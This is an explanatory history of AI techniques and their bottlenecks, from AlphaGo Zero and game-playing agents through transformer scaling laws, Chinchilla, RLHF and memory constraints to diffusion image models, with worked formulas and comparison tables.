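The time AlphaGo Zero took to go from strong human to superhuman play depends on how one defines those levels. Two rough benchmarks are the network trained on human games, for strong human play, and AlphaGo Lee, for play just beyond the best humans. AlphaGo Zero passed the first within its first 24 hours of training and the second at about 36 hours, so the step took at least 12 hours and less than 36. Some forecasters use this run as an analogy for a future paradigm. But those hours cover only one training run of a finished algorithm, whereas DeepMind took two years to get from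 the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero.

Part of the improvement came from residual connections, a technique from image recognition. In a test on fixed data, Silver and colleagues found that these connections added over 600 Elo points compared with AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design. Using one network to choose moves and evaluate positions, instead of two, added about another 600.

### The machinery of simulated experience

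Once training was stable, progress depended on how much experience a team could generate. *Deep In-GPU Experience Replay* (2018) describes how DeepMind had run the Atari agent as 100 parallel bundles, each with its own copy of the game, replay memory and learner.

AlphaGo Zero needed far more computing power to train than to play. The finished program played on one machine with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee had used 48. AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run consisted of 4.9 million games, with about 0.4 seconds of search for each move. If a game lasted around 200 moves, that comes to more than 12 years of continuous search, so about 1,500 searches had to run at once.

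AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), used the same method for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It used about 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games and only 64 newer ones to train the network. In chess it overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after four hours of training. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied far more on how well it evaluated positions than on how many it searched. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero also slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go, without using the board's symmetries.

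Video games needed even more experience. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight in real time, and neither can see the whole map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used an existing learning algorithm at enormous scale. By OpenAI's count, the 2018 version played about 180 years of games a day. It used 128,000 processor cores, mostly to run the game, and 256 GPUs to train the network. By April 2019, when it beat the reigning world champions, OG, the system had played for the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months.

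The team also had to build tools to keep such a long run going. One, which they called surgery, fitted the old weights into a changed network so that they did not have to restart training after a redesign or a game update. Even so, the agent could play only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which players also manage an economy. Each agent in an early version, which appeared in January 2019, trained for 14 days on 16 TPUs and experienced up to 200 years of play, according to DeepMind (quoted in bit-tech). The Register (2019) reports that the final version used 384 TPUs over 44 days, and calculates that this would cost about $3.2 million at public rental prices, which DeepMind presumably did not pay. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*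 that it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. It still fell short of superhuman play, since between 50 and 100 people could beat it, according to HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster*.

### Exploration without prior knowledge

DeepMind (2019) first trained AlphaStar to imitate human games rather than starting it from random play. Imitation alone let it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time. The agents then competed in a league, where some developed counter-strategies to the others.

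The need for a head start had already shown up in Atari games. DQN explored by choosing a random action some of the time, which works if random play occasionally scores. If a reward required 20 particular actions in a row, with 18 to choose from at each step, random play would succeed about once in 10²⁵ attempts. Real games allow many routes to a reward, but in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross rooms full of traps to fetch a key, rewards are so rare that ordinary exploration found almost none.

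In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) started the agent from points that human players had reached. This substantially improved results on Montezuma's Revenge and on Private Eye, another game with rare rewards. These starting points let the agent practise in parts of the game it would not have found by itself.

People who play Montezuma's Revenge for the first time already know that keys open doors and that falling is dangerous. Researchers call this kind of knowledge a prior. An agent that starts with random weights has no priors, and an open-ended task such as booking a trip online requires many of them.

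### Yao's argument

Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, makes this the central point of *The Second Half* (2025). He divides RL into an algorithm, an environment (the task and its rules) and priors. In his account, researchers spent decades on algorithms, treated the environment as given and ignored priors. OpenAI then turned to environments. It released Gym, a standard set of games and other tasks. It also tried to turn the internet and ordinary computer programs into games through two projects, World of Bits and Universe. This focus on environments produced good agents for Dota 2 and for a robotic hand, but OpenAI never came close to solving web navigation, and agents trained in one domain did not work in another.

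Yao argues that RL had lacked the extensive knowledge of the world that language pretraining gives models before any RL begins. He concludes that the field had its priorities backwards and that the algorithm may be the most trivial part.

AlphaGo Zero learned Go by self-play, without human games or language, and beat a network of the same design trained on human games. AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi without human games, and OpenAI Five learned by self-play without imitating people. Human knowledge was unnecessary in these games, and the comparison in Go suggests that training a program only to copy people can limit its performance.

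These successes depended on conditions that are rare outside games. Silver and colleagues list what they built into AlphaGo Zero: the exact rules, a way of scoring finished games, a network shaped like the board, and the board's symmetries. The rules let the program simulate any sequence of moves perfectly with very little computation. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so even random play produces a training signal. An agent that plays itself also always has an opponent of its own strength. A live website or a physical robot offers no exact simulator, and an agent can't practice on either for 45,000 years.

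The same conditions help explain the lack of transfer. AlphaZero's algorithm was general, but DeepMind trained a new network from scratch for each game. A network that takes in a 19 × 19 board and outputs Go moves cannot read a web page. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding. DeepMind later made a breakthrough there, but its AlphaFold system learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already worked out.

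Another explanation for the stall is a shortage of usable rewards. In a 2024 comment that Willison reproduced, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that open-ended tasks have no equivalent of winning the game. Nobody can score a summary of an article as objectively as a game of Go, and a model trained against a substitute score soon learns to exploit that score's flaws. This argument is convincing for writing, but less so for the web tasks that OpenAI's agents failed at. It is easy to check whether a program has booked the right flight, so Yao's explanation fits those tasks better.

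His own evidence shows that a prior was not enough either. In 2019 he applied RL to GPT-2, an early language model, in text-based adventure games. The agent needed millions of steps to improve at a single game, and its skill did not transfer to new ones. He thinks the problem eased only when models could reason in words before acting, which let them apply what they had learned from text to unfamiliar situations. Ashvin Nair, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, is more doubtful. He argues in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025) that RL still does not generalise beyond the range of tasks used in training.

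Yao is probably right about what open-ended tasks lacked, but his claim that the field should have reversed its priorities relies on hindsight. A researcher who agreed with him in 2013 would have had no suitable prior, because the transformer did not yet exist and nobody had trained a language model at the necessary scale.

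## Transformer language models, 2017 to 2026

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. Predicting well takes some knowledge of grammar and the world, the kind of prior that the game-playing agents lacked. The text itself contains the right answer, so the internet supplies a huge number of examples.

Language models were trained on very large amounts of text well before 2017. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recall a 2005 talk in which Google presented a translation system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. Its language model counted how often short sequences of words occurred. Each doubling of the text improved the translations by about the same amount. By 2007 Google was using 2 trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. But counts of short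 sequences cannot capture relationships between words that are far apart, and the neural networks that could were slow to train.

### Recurrence and attention

Those networks were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers called the hidden state:

h(t) = f(h(t − 1), x(t))

Here x(t) is the current token and h(t − 1), the previous state, summarizes everything before it. The program cannot calculate the 500th state until it has the 499th. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that extra processors do not remove this wait, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the text. A team can train on many texts at once, but memory limits how many long texts it can include.

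Attention lets each token draw directly on any other token. Researchers had mostly used it as an addition to recurrent networks. At Google, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and kept the attention, and called the result the transformer. For each token, the network calculates a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. A query that matches another token's key well gives that token's value a large weight:

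Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ holds the match scores for all pairs of tokens, and d is the number of dimensions in each key vector. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing so large that the gradients almost vanish during training. The softmax then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

In the sentence "The cat slept because it was tired", the word "it" might have scaled scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "because", ignoring the other words. The softmax raises e to each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new representation of "it" consists mostly of the value for "cat". A language model also masks later tokens, since it could otherwise copy the token it has to predict.

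Within a layer, each position's result can be computed without the results for other positions, so during training the program can process every token of a text at once, which suits GPUs. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length n. For short texts, attention still takes fewer operations than recurrence. An attention layer takes roughly n² × d operations and a recurrent layer n × d², where d now stands for how many numbers represent each token. With 50 tokens and 512 numbers each, that is about 1.3 million operations for attention and 13 million for recurrence, and the recurrent layer has to perform its 50 steps one after another.

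"Attention Is All You Need" both proposed the transformer and reported its breakthrough in translation. The GPUs and millions of translated sentences used for training were already available. The larger of the paper's two models scored 28.4 on an English-to-German test, using a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from several models combined. The larger transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs, with less than a third of the computation used for that earlier result. The smaller one trained in twelve hours and also beat every earlier system in German, though not in French.

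Besides training faster, transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, the usual kind of recurrent network. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones. Training the LSTMs for longer would not have closed that gap.

### Willingness to spend

OpenAI soon tested the design at a larger scale. Its *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (weights) and training data. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 8 million web pages. To get decent text without paying anyone to check it, the team used pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. GPT-2 set records on several tests of text prediction without training on the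 texts those tests came from.

Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, according to an estimate by Andrej Karpathy quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026. The estimate covers 32 chips for a week and excludes salaries and experiments. Even so, a large company could have paid for a run a hundred times as big in 2019, but it needed a reason to think the money would not be wasted.

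Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, supplied one. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the loss followed simple formulas called scaling laws. With plenty of data, the law for a model with N parameters was

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Similar laws held for data and compute, and the team saw no sign of them levelling off. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A laboratory could now use small training runs to predict how much a large one would reduce the loss, but it could not use the formula to predict what a model with a lower loss would be able to do.

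GPT-3 followed within months. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type, and its training took about 14,000 times as much arithmetic as that of the larger transformer of 2017. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, wanted to avoid retraining a model on thousands of labelled examples for every new task, so they put a description of the task and a few examples into the text that GPT-3 was to continue. It answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions correctly with no examples and 71.2% with a few. The latter score matched or beat those of models retrained for the task that also had to answer from memory. GPT-3 did much worse on some tests of reading comprehension and logical inference. For many tasks, however, more compute had reduced the need for labelled data, which the strict minimum rule does not allow for.

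### Model size or data

A laboratory with a large budget then had to decide how to divide it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. By their formula, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. The field largely followed this advice. GPT-3, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter MT-NLG were all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

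At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and Gopher. Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP shows what the rule implies:

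1. Substitute D = 20N, which gives 5.76 × 10²³ = 6 × N × 20N = 120N².
2. Solve for the size: N = √(4.8 × 10²¹), or about 69 billion parameters.
3. Multiply by 20 for the data: about 1.4 trillion tokens.

The team trained Chinchilla, a model with almost exactly these proportions. It answered 67.6% of the questions in a broad exam-style test correctly, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. It was also a quarter of Gopher's size, so it took less compute to run.

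Hoffmann and colleagues modelled the loss as a fixed minimum plus one term for limited size and another for limited data. With the constants from a later correction of their fit, which Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reproduce, the formula is

L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.3478 + 2085.4 / D^0.3658

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
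|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

Gopher was trained on too little data for its size, and making it bigger would have gained very little. The formula implies that a model with a better balance of parameters and data could have matched Gopher with about half the compute, even though the difference in total loss looks small.

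The mistaken advice lasted from January 2020 to March 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the mistake to the learning-rate schedule, which lowers the step size as training proceeds. The 2020 study had used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation by repeating the 2020 method and changing one thing at a time. It measured the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

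| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
| As in 2020 | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, the period of small steps at the start | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Constant schedule, but with step size, batch size and optimiser tuned for each model size | 0.50 |

The schedule made little difference. The last layer mattered because it scores every token in the vocabulary, which takes most of the compute in a very small model but hardly any in a large one. Pearce and Song also attribute much of the error to vocabulary-related parameters that the 2020 study left out. In the table, counting the last layer closes only about two-fifths of the gap. Both papers nevertheless trace the problem to details that distort results for small models, and support the 2022 exponent.

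*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author says he is not an expert, suggests that nobody noticed the error for two years because it did little harm until training runs became huge, and because exposing it required many expensive runs. The first reason is plausible, since even at Gopher's scale the loss in efficiency was only a factor of about two. The second is harder to accept. Porian and colleagues recovered the right exponent with models of under a billion parameters, and each run they analysed used at most about 1/22,000 of Gopher's compute. They knew what answer to look for, but any laboratory that could afford Gopher could have afforded the check, so the scarce input in those two years was careful experimental work.

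Laboratories have since trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The rule minimises the cost of training, but a company with millions of users also pays to run the model and may prefer a smaller one trained for longer. *More Compute Is What You Need* (2024) notes that Meta's Llama 3 models performed very well with about ten times the recommended amount of text. Its preliminary results suggest that total compute matters far more than how it is split between model size and training text. That fits a formula in which moderate changes to the split have little effect on performance, but Gopher is evidence that a large enough imbalance does matter.

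### Instructions and human feedback

A model trained only to continue text does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with a question about Spain, because many web pages contain lists of quiz questions. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described a remedy in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three stages:

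1. The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 requests, and the model learned to imitate them. This is instruction tuning.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's responses to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first stage.

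The second stage turns rankings into a training signal with the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts a 0.73 probability that the contractor preferred A. If the contractor preferred B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. The penalty in the third stage limits how far the language model can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Such exploitation is the danger Karpathy saw in substitute scores.

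Raters preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times as large. For the largest model, the extra training used less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. ChatGPT, which used the same approach, came out in November 2022 and let people with no training use language models.

This complicates Astral Codex Ten's account of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT. Scaling took up much of that time, and feedback can only bring out skills that pretraining has already produced. But a bigger GPT-3 would not have solved the problem that feedback solved. OpenAI had been trying versions of the method on language models since 2019, so it needed some of that time to learn how to collect and use human judgements.

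Saphra and colleagues warn that people asked for a quick preference tend to reward superficial qualities of a text. As models improve, the remaining errors also become subtler and harder for raters to spot. Saphra and colleagues compare this with machine translation after 2005, when better systems also made evaluation the harder problem.

### Long texts and memory traffic

GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, a few pages of text, which is too little for a long conversation or a large computer program. Each attention calculation at that length compares about 4.2 million pairs of tokens. For a text 64 times as long, it compares about 17 billion pairs.

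Moving attention scores to and from memory was a bigger bottleneck than calculating them. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its calculating units. Ordinary attention programs wrote the whole table of scores to main memory, read it back to apply the softmax, and wrote out the result. In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford published FlashAttention, a kernel that splits the table into blocks small enough for the fast memory.

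FlashAttention processes the scores in blocks and keeps a running total, because the softmax divides by a total over all the scores. In the example of the cat, a first block containing the scores 2 and 1 gives 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11. A second block adds 1 for the score of 0, and the total is again 11.11. Whenever the total changes, the program rescales the partial result, so the answer is exact and the full table never has to go into main memory. The program does slightly more arithmetic, because it recalculates some scores during backpropagation, but it finishes sooner. According to the February 2026 forum post, the speedup is up to three times for some training setups and less for others.

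Memory is also scarce when a model generates text. The model produces one token at a time, and computing each new token requires the keys and values of all earlier ones, so the program keeps them in memory. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with a key and a value of 12,288 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 4.7 megabytes per token. A single user's conversation of 100,000 tokens would take up 472 gigabytes, which would require six of the 80-gigabyte GPUs common in 2022.

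Each attention layer divides its work among parallel "heads", 96 in GPT-3, each with its own keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, which shares one set among all the heads. This would shrink the 472 gigabytes to about 5 but reduce quality somewhat. Later variants recovered most of the lost quality, according to the same post. Grouped-query attention shares a set among a few heads, and latent attention, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stores a compressed version of the keys and values. Another technique, YaRN, adapts a model trained mostly on short texts to long ones with little further training. In February 2024 Google announced a model that accepted a million tokens. The arithmetic in ordinary attention still grows with the square of the text's length, so other researchers have tried to replace attention.

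### The supply of text

Chinchilla's result, and then overtraining, made text more valuable. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimated the usable stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that laboratories would be training on all of it between 2026 and 2032.

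At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters, using about 47,000 times Gopher's compute. At 200 tokens per parameter, the text would run out at a tenth of that compute. The largest publicly reported training sets are still well below the estimate. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3 in 2025, including text generated by its earlier models. Laboratories can also reuse text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as new text.

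Synthetic text, meaning text generated by models, adds to the supply of training text. Its best-established use is distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. This makes small models much better, but it does not obviously help a laboratory whose model is already the best. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on unfiltered output from earlier models get worse, because rare facts and phrasings disappear. Synthetic text is more useful if a program or a person can check it.

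Laboratories also pay doctors, programmers and other specialists to write and correct examples. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that companies spend billions of dollars a year on this, and infers that it must improve their best models. The spending shows that the companies believe it helps, but the post doesn't measure the effect. If the companies are right, part of the shortage has moved from text to experts' time. Text is still scarce in most languages, and Saphra and colleagues note that machine translation remains impossible for the vast majority of the world's roughly 7,000 languages for this reason.

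### Electric power, memory chips and buildings

As language models entered routine use, companies needed resources to run them as well as to train them, and physical supplies became a limit. This limit may not be visible in a budget, because a cheap input can still be the bottleneck if a company cannot get more of it in time. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) analysed four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that energy made up only 2–6% of the cost of developing them, compared with 47–64% for hardware and 29–49% for research staff. A laboratory could easily pay double for electricity, but a new grid connection or power station may take years.

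The International Energy Agency estimated in April 2025 that data centres of all kinds used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. The strain is local, because a large training cluster needs its power in one place. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his company risked having chips it could not plug in, because it was short of power and of finished buildings close to it. Some companies have found ways to avoid waiting for grid power. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, with portable gas turbines supplying part of the power.

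Memory chips ran short as well. AI processors store the model's weights and the saved keys and values in stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory. According to the American manufacturer Micron, making this memory takes about three times as much factory capacity as making the same amount of ordinary memory, so AI orders also reduce the supply for phones and laptops. SK Hynix, the leading producer, reported in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. Two months later, Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers and expected supplies to stay tight beyond 2026. New memory factories take years to build. In the meantime, an attention variant that uses less memory can relieve some of the shortage by letting the same chips serve more users.

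## Diffusion models for images, video and text, 2015 to 2026

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. When researchers published the method in 2015, GPUs, frameworks such as Theano and large collections of web images already existed, and the method needed no labels. But few people used it over the next five years. An improved version appeared in 2020, and by 2022 people with no technical training were using its successors to turn written descriptions into pictures.

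### Adding noise and removing it

*Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) took the idea behind diffusion models from physics. A drop of ink in water starts with a complicated shape and spreads until the water is evenly coloured. The starting shape is hard to describe, but undoing one tiny step of the spreading is fairly easy, so a network that can undo every step can get from the simple state back to the complicated one.

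For images, the program shrinks every pixel value slightly towards zero, adds a little random noise, and repeats. After t steps, the result is

x(t) = √a(t) × x(0) + √(1 − a(t)) × ε

Here x(0) is the original image, ε is random noise, and a(t) falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. The formula lets the program jump to any step without calculating the earlier ones. The network receives the noisy image and the step number, and predicts the noise. In the simplified form that became standard in 2020, the loss is

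loss = average of (ε − predicted ε)²

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, a(t) is 0.25 and the noise is −1. The noisy pixel is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.866 = −0.466. If the network predicts the noise as −0.9, the loss for this pixel is 0.01. Solving the first formula for x(0) with the predicted noise gives 0.63, a fair guess at the original 0.8.

To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and runs the steps backwards:

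1. The network predicts the noise in the current image.
2. The program removes a small part of that noise and adds a little fresh noise.
3. The program repeats this with the same network until it reaches step 0.

Removing all the noise at once would produce a blurred image, because many different pictures could have led to the same very noisy image, and the network's best single prediction is an average of them. Removing the noise in small steps lets the program determine the large shapes first and the details last.

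### Five years with few users

The 2015 model learned to generate handwritten digits, small photographs, tree bark and artificial patterns of overlapping discs. On a rough measure of how well its digits matched real ones, it scored 317 bits, close to the 325 of an early generative adversarial network (GAN). GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had proposed a year earlier, train two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. They soon became the established method for generating images.

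GANs did much better on photographs. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023), diffusion models covered the full variety of their training images, but their pictures looked worse and took far too long to generate. Sohl-Dickstein recalled, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting". In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser published a closely related method with much better images. Song had not heard of the 2015 work until Sohl-Dickstein emailed him.

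In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) combined the two lines of work and changed both the training objective and the network. The original objective came from probability theory and gave a lot of weight to nearly clean images, where the network learns to remove noise that people can barely see. Their simplified objective weights all steps equally. They also had the network predict the noise instead of the average of the slightly cleaner image. They tested the changes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID uses an image-recognition network to compare the features of generated and real images, and a lower score is better.

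| Network predicts | Objective | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly cleaner image | Original | 13.22 |
| Noise | Original | 13.51 |
| Slightly cleaner image | Simplified | Training unstable |
| Noise | Simplified | 3.17 |

Neither change helped by itself, which may be one reason why nobody found the combination sooner.

The new network was a U-Net, which shrinks an image through a series of layers and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts between layers of the same size. It also used residual connections and attention, and it encoded the step number the way transformers encode positions. Most of these parts were newer than the 2015 proposal and came from researchers working on other problems.

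A shortage of compute explains the delay less well. The CIFAR-10 model took 10.6 hours to train on hardware that Ho and colleagues compare to eight V100 GPUs, or about 85 GPU-hours. A well-equipped laboratory in 2015 could probably have trained it in a few weeks, although finding the right design would have taken many such runs. The method still needed a better objective, a better network and people willing to work on it while its pictures looked poor.

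### The contest with adversarial networks

The diffusion model's FID of 3.17 was slightly better than the 3.26 of the best GAN trained without labels, but a GAN that used labels reached 2.67. GANs were also still well ahead on larger images. On 256 × 256 pictures of churches, StyleGAN2 scored 3.86 and the diffusion model scored 7.89.

In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) of OpenAI suspected that GANs still made better images than diffusion models because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures and because a GAN's user could trade variety for quality. They first improved the diffusion model's U-Net, partly by adding attention at more layers and borrowing a building block from BigGAN, a leading GAN. They then added guidance, which uses a separate classifier to calculate how to change the noisy image during generation to make it look more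 like, say, a corgi. The program shifts each step in that direction, and a larger shift gives more convincing but less varied corgis.

The comparison on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels shows both effects. Precision is the share of generated images that an automatic measure rates as realistic, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of what the model can generate.

| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
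|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion without guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion with guidance, 250 steps | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion with guidance, 25 steps | 5.44 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

This breakthrough came six years after diffusion models were proposed and eleven months after the improved version. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Topology Optimization* (2022), which applied diffusion to designing mechanical parts, attributes the method's sudden popularity to this result.

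*Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) reported that StyleGAN-XL, a later GAN, matched a diffusion model about four times its size (166 million parameters against 675 million) and generated images faster. Image quality on a fixed set of categories therefore doesn't fully explain why diffusion took over, and ease of training probably mattered more. In a GAN, each network's target moves as the other one learns, and the generator can get stuck producing only a few kinds of picture. A diffusion model's target is fixed, so a laboratory could train it on much more varied images without the training collapsing.

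### Compute per image

Once the pictures were good, the computation needed to train the models and generate images became the limit. Dhariwal and Nichol's models took 150 to 1,000 V100-days to train. Generating 50,000 images took about five days on one A100 GPU, or nearly nine seconds per image.

In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the information in a digital image describes details too fine for people to notice, but a pixel-based diffusion model uses compute on all of it. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers and reconstructs it. The diffusion model then works only on the compressed version, and the second network turns the result into pixels in a single pass.

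A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 numbers. Shrinking each side by a factor of 8 and keeping four numbers per position leaves 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. Rombach and colleagues trained models with different compression factors for the same number of steps on one GPU. Factors from 4 to 16 worked best. Training was slow with little or no compression, and a factor of 32 lost too much detail. After two million steps, the model with a factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the model trained directly on pixels. In another test, on filling in missing parts of photographs, compression made training and generation at least 2.7 times faster and improved the images.

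The autoencoder learned partly through an adversarial objective, so the incumbent's method became a component of its replacement.

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model that ran on a gaming GPU. Hobbyists could install it with free software libraries and expect it to work, which meets the definition of routine use. Diffusion models therefore matured about two years after the 2020 paper and seven years after they were proposed. Training Stable Diffusion took about 150,000 A100-hours by its developers' account, several times more compute than the pixel-based models of 2021. Compression had reduced the compute needed for each training step, and the developers used the freed compute to train for longer on far more images.

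### Captions

Dhariwal and Nichol's guidance required labelled categories, so it didn't suit free-form requests such as "a goldfish drinking cola on a beach". A model that follows such requests has to learn from images paired with text. Rombach and colleagues connected the two with attention, in which each position in the image supplies a query and the words supply the keys and values.

They trained a model with 1.45 billion parameters on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web images with the text that websites had attached to them. They also used a newer form of guidance that needs no classifier. During training, the program sometimes leaves out the caption, so the network learns to predict the noise with and without it. During generation, the program exaggerates the difference:

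noise used = prediction without caption + s × (prediction with caption − prediction without caption)

When s is 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the caption. Raising s to 1.5 improved the model's FID on a standard set of captioned photographs from 23.31 to 12.63.

The supply of captioned images grew quickly, and LAION's next collection, in 2022, had 5.85 billion pairs. The bottleneck then moved from the number of captions to their quality, because web captions often name a product or a file without describing the picture. For DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed descriptions and used these for 95% of the training captions. A model could relieve this bottleneck because describing a picture is easier than generating one.

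### Fewer steps

A GAN generates an image in one pass through its network, while the 2020 diffusion model needed 1,000 passes. Better solvers reduced this number without retraining. In 2020, Jiaming Song and colleagues showed with their DDIM method that the program can leave out the fresh noise at each step. The path from noise to image then becomes a smooth curve, which the program can follow in longer steps. *A timeline of sampling methods of diffusion models*, a post on the Oxford research group blog BLOPIG, notes that the main solvers differ largely in their noise schedules and in how they turn the network's prediction into an image.

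Very long steps leave the curve, so sampling in fewer than about ten steps usually required distillation. In progressive distillation, which Tim Salimans and Jonathan Ho published in 2022, a student network learns to do in one step what its teacher does in two. The student then becomes the teacher for the next round, and eleven rounds reduce 8,192 steps to 4. In 2023 Yang Song and colleagues at OpenAI trained consistency models, which learn to go from any point on the curve directly to its end.

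| Method | Images | Network passes before | Network passes after | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM (2020) | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 4.67 |
| DDIM with guidance (2021) | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 250 | 25 | 5.44 |
| Progressive distillation (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 8,192 | 4 | 3.00 |
| Consistency distillation (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 35 | 1 | 3.55 |

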